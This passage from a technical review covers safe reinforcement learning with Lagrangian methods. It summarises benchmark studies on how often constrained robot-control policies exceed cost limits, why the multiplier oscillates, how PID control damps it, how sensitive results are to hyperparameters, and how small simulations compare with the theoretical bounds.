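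Two recent studies are large enough to show how often the methods fail. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) ran PPO 2,480 times on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, for 35 million steps per run. They trained with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, then compared three ways of choosing the multiplier: the best fixed value, the ordinary update, and a PID controller (explained in the section on oscillation). The comparison used two cost limits per task and ten random seeds.

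*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster simulator that runs entirely on a graphics processor. The paper tests seven safe methods, and PPO without a constraint, on eight tasks at three difficulty levels. Each setting had ten seeds, with 500 million steps per run and a cost limit of 25 per episode.

### How often final policies exceed the limit

The table shows in how many of the 24 settings studied by Tomilin and colleagues the final cost, averaged over ten runs, was below 25.

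| Method | How it treats the cost | Settings within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | Ordinary multiplier update | 23 |
| FOCOPS | Multiplier and a penalty on large policy changes | 20 |
| PPO with PID control | Multiplier set by a controller | 19 |
| P3O | Penalty that grows after violations | 17 |
| CRPO | Alternates between reward and cost steps | 14 |
| PPO with cost penalty | Fixed price of 1 | 12 |
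| PPO-Sauté | Remaining budget as part of the state | 6 |
| PPO | Ignores the cost | 3 |

The seven safe methods exceeded the limit in 57 of 168 cases, about a third. Many of these excesses were small, and the PID version never exceeded the limit by more than 1.5. A method that steers the cost towards exactly 25, the limit, will often end slightly above it. The remedy in the theory is to train against a stricter limit, and Spoor and colleagues also raise this as a question for practitioners.

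A policy can also stay below the limit by doing almost nothing. On the hardest level of Spider Lift, a six-legged robot has to walk while keeping four of its feet off the ground. PPO-Lagrangian had a cost of 1.4 and a reward of 0.0 there, while unconstrained PPO had a cost of 135.9 and a reward of 15.6. The limit was too loose to matter in the three settings where unconstrained PPO met it.

The results for CRPO and PPO-Sauté show that a method's theoretical basis doesn't predict its ranking in experiments. CRPO has a convergence proof, but it exceeded the limit on the speed-limited humanoid at all three levels, with a cost of up to 36.3. PPO-Sauté adds the remaining budget to the state, much as SA-CVI-UCB adds the shortfall, but it lacks the Huber potential that SA-CVI-UCB's proof relies on. Its performance depends heavily on the discount applied to the budget. On Point Goal, a discount of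 0.95 led to a cost of 99.8, while 0.999 led to a cost of 0.2 and a reward of −0.6.

In the experiments of Spoor and colleagues, 18 of 48 average costs were above the limit:

- The ordinary update exceeded it in 4 of 16 settings, by at most 11%.
- The PID controller exceeded it in 7. On one navigation task its average cost was 27.5 for a limit of 10.
- The best fixed multiplier also exceeded it in 7.

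These counts understate how many individual runs failed. If the costs of ten runs all lie between 0 and a limit L and have mean m, their standard deviation cannot exceed about 1.05·√(m(L − m)). The reported standard deviation exceeds this bound in 11 of the 30 settings with an acceptable average, so at least one of the ten runs in each must have broken the limit. For example, the ordinary update on the hopping robot had an average cost of 24.5 against a limit of 25, with a standard deviation of 6.2.

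Averaging cost across seeds lets safe runs offset unsafe ones, just as signed violation lets safe episodes offset unsafe ones. Averaging over training has the same effect within a run. Spoor and colleagues average the cost over the last 5% of each run, which covers about 88 successive batches of data. If the policy swings between safe and unsafe behaviour during that time, the average can still look acceptable.

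### Violation during training

Most benchmark tables report only the end of training. Tomilin and colleagues also measured the average excess over the limit throughout training, counting safe periods as zero and dividing by the limit. This measure is close to hard violation per episode.

P3O had the best average score for learning quickly and the most violation on every task but one. On the speed-limited humanoid, its cost exceeded the limit of 25 by more than 25 per episode on average. If episodes last the full 2,000 steps, the run has 250,000 episodes, so the total excess was more than six million. Yet its final cost was 19.3, and the results table marks it as safe. PPO-Lagrangian and the PID version also exceeded the limit on this task during training and met it at the end.

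On Point Push and Point Circle, every method tested violated the limit noticeably, because the agent first had to learn which behaviour was unsafe. The theory predicts this for an agent that starts without a safe policy or a known safe action.

### Why the multiplier oscillates

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020), treat training as a control problem. The ordinary update adds up past excesses, which engineers call integral control. A simple model shows the consequence. Let x be the current excess cost, Y* the correct price, and c the speed at which the policy reacts to the price. Then

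dx/dt = −c(Y − Y*) and dY/dt = ηx.

Differentiating the first equation gives x″ = −cηx, which also describes a weight on a frictionless spring. The cost swings around the limit indefinitely, and the Lagrange multiplier follows a quarter of a cycle behind. Stooke and colleagues observed this lag in training. The multiplier is at its highest when the cost falls back to the limit, so the agent becomes more cautious than it needs to be.

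Their remedy is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. The proportional term adds K_P·x directly to the price, and the equation becomes

x″ = −cK_I·x − cK_P·x′,

where K_I is the weight on accumulated excess. The second term acts like friction and damps the swings. The derivative term raises the price when the cost is rising, even before it reaches the limit. The entropy and quadratic terms in RPG-PD damp the cycle too, with a proof that covers the last policy.

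The two large studies got different results for PID control. Tomilin and colleagues found that it violated the limit less during training than the ordinary update on every task where either method violated it, while Spoor and colleagues found that it exceeded the limit more often. The difference probably comes from the settings. Spoor and colleagues used K_P = K_I = 0.0001, so a cost 10 units above the limit added only 0.001 to the multiplier through the proportional term, which provides almost no damping. By their formulas, the ordinary update also moved the multiplier 350 times as far as the integral term did for the same excess. Raising the multiplier by 1 through the integral term took a total excess of 10,000 units, or 10 units in each of 1,000 batches, and a run had only 1,750 batches. Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one PID configuration.

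*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. The ordinary and PID Lagrangian updates are special cases of this method. The evidence for it comes only from simulation.

Oscillation gets worse when the limit applies in every state and a neural network predicts each state's multiplier. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one reason is that the network generalises from a hazard to the safe area around it and penalises both.

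### Sensitivity to the learning rate

According to earlier sources, the multiplier's learning rate η needs careful tuning. In *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022), Lagrangian methods were sensitive to η, and the oscillating multiplier visibly distorted the learning curves. *Safety-Gymnasium* states that a high rate causes excessive oscillation and a low one causes slow learning. *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for the common software library OmniSafe, states that a large rate or starting value can reduce reward and a small one can lead to violations.

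Tomilin and colleagues found much less sensitivity. Raising the learning rate from 3 to 30 changed the final cost of PPO-Lagrangian from 24.5 to 25.0 on Point Goal and from 25.2 to 24.9 on Point Push. The change mattered only on Reacher Reach, where a robot arm avoids hazards on a table. There the cost rose from 24.0 to 28.3 and the reward fell from 56.8 to 40.6.

This does not refute the older findings. The sweep covers a tenfold range with three seeds per value, and each run collects data from 2,048 simulations at once, which makes the cost estimates less noisy. It also reports the final cost, which can be close to the limit even if the multiplier swung widely during training.

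Settings unrelated to safety mattered more for reward. PPO's clip parameter controls how far an update may move the policy. Lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 raised PPO-Lagrangian's reward on Point Push from 25 to 81, with almost the same constraint cost. PPO-Lagrangian then beat FOCOPS, which had been well ahead. Rankings of safe methods may therefore partly reflect how well someone tuned the underlying PPO.

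The entropy reward had a similar effect. PPO-Lagrangian earned 4.7 on Point Push without it and 70.1 with it at four times the default strength. This agrees with the theory's emphasis on exploration.

### Why the best fixed price is not enough

One possible remedy for oscillation is to choose the multiplier in advance and hold it constant. Spoor and colleagues tried this, using their sweep to pick the multiplier whose cost should match each limit. The average cost was 506 on the four-legged robot, where the limit was 400, and 4.8 on the circling task, where the limit was 25.

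Several policies can be equally good at the correct Lagrange multiplier, as with the delivery robot's two routes, and training may end at any of them. The results for the simulated cheetah look like such a case. The mean cost was 284 with a standard deviation of 428, against a limit of 400, so some runs must have had costs far above the limit and others far below it.

The sweep also gives a curve of reward against cost for each task. In the theory, the slope of this curve is the correct multiplier, and where the curve is steep, a stricter limit greatly reduces reward. The slope differs between tasks and along a single curve, and the best way of setting the multiplier changes with it. Spoor and colleagues therefore recommend testing every method at several limits.

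The curve for the hopping robot cannot be the true trade-off between reward and cost. It is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. The best reward over all policies is a concave function of the cost limit, because an agent can always choose at random between a low-cost policy and a high-cost one. Such a mixture would lie above the flatter section. Either training missed better policies there, or averaging and smoothing over seeds distorted the curve.

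### Simulations in the theory papers

The authors of regret bounds usually test their algorithms on very small problems.

| Experiment | What the agent observes | Actions | Steps per run | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-CVI-UCB | One of 8 states | 2 | 32,000 | 10 |
| Adaptive FTRL | One of 12 states | 16 | 50,000 | 5 |
| Spoor and colleagues | Continuous sensor readings | Continuous | 35 million | 10 |
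| Tomilin and colleagues | Up to 376 numbers | Up to 17 motor commands | 500 million | 10 |

Yu and colleagues compared SA-CVI-UCB with earlier algorithms in an average-reward experiment. They computed the Slater constant and the spans of the best policy from the true model and gave them to the algorithm, which a real operator could not do. They also varied the size of every algorithm's bonus from a tenth to ten times a simplified default. SA-CVI-UCB had sublinear regret and violation at the default size and below, while each competitor's regret or violation grew linearly for at least one size. The theorem's bonus is about six times the default or more, which is above the sizes that worked.

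In the same test, an algorithm by Chen, Jain and Luo (2022) gained reward by violating the constraint. It had negative regret, meaning that it earned more than the best safe policy, and would have ranked first on regret alone. But its violation grew linearly, because its planning step allows some slack in the limit in every artificial episode of seven steps.

In the October 2026 experiment on adaptive FTRL, Yu and colleagues changed the rules for both the bonus and the penalty weight on constraint violations. With the theorem's constants, the penalty weight would have stayed below one millionth for all 5,000 episodes, and the agent would have ignored the constraint. They used a value about 1,700 times as large for κ, the constant that sets how fast the weight grows. The experiment covered only a fixed constraint known in advance and did not include the version for hard violation.

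Such simulations can show that a design fails even on an easy problem, as several of the competing ones did, but they provide little evidence about deep agents, which have to learn their own features and cannot visit every state.

### Where deep agents do better than the bounds

Deep agents learn far faster than any of the bounds guarantees. To check their simulator against Safety-Gymnasium, Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian on a four-legged robot with a speed limit. In both simulators, the agent reached a reward of about 3,000 within two million steps, or 2,000 full-length episodes, with its cost oscillating around the limit of 25. The linear-MDP bound in the previous section becomes informative only after 1.7 × 10¹³ episodes.

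Almost all the tasks in these experiments make learning easier by rewarding the robot at every step for moving forward or getting closer to a goal, so it soon learns which way to go from random variation in its actions. The regret and violation bounds also have to cover much harder environments.

The advantage shrinks as the tasks get harder. On the hardest level of the walking task with hazards on the path, PPO-Lagrangian's reward was less than a fifth of unconstrained PPO's. Its cost was 14.8, below the limit of 25, so it was more cautious than necessary. Starting from a policy trained without the constraint helped on this task, but on Reacher Reach it left every method except FOCOPS above the cost limit.

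Learning from camera images is harder than learning from sensor readings. Tomilin and colleagues trained four methods on 64 × 64 pixel images. On three navigation tasks, the constrained methods earned less reward and did not reliably meet the limit. On the other five tasks, no method learned a useful policy, not even unconstrained PPO.
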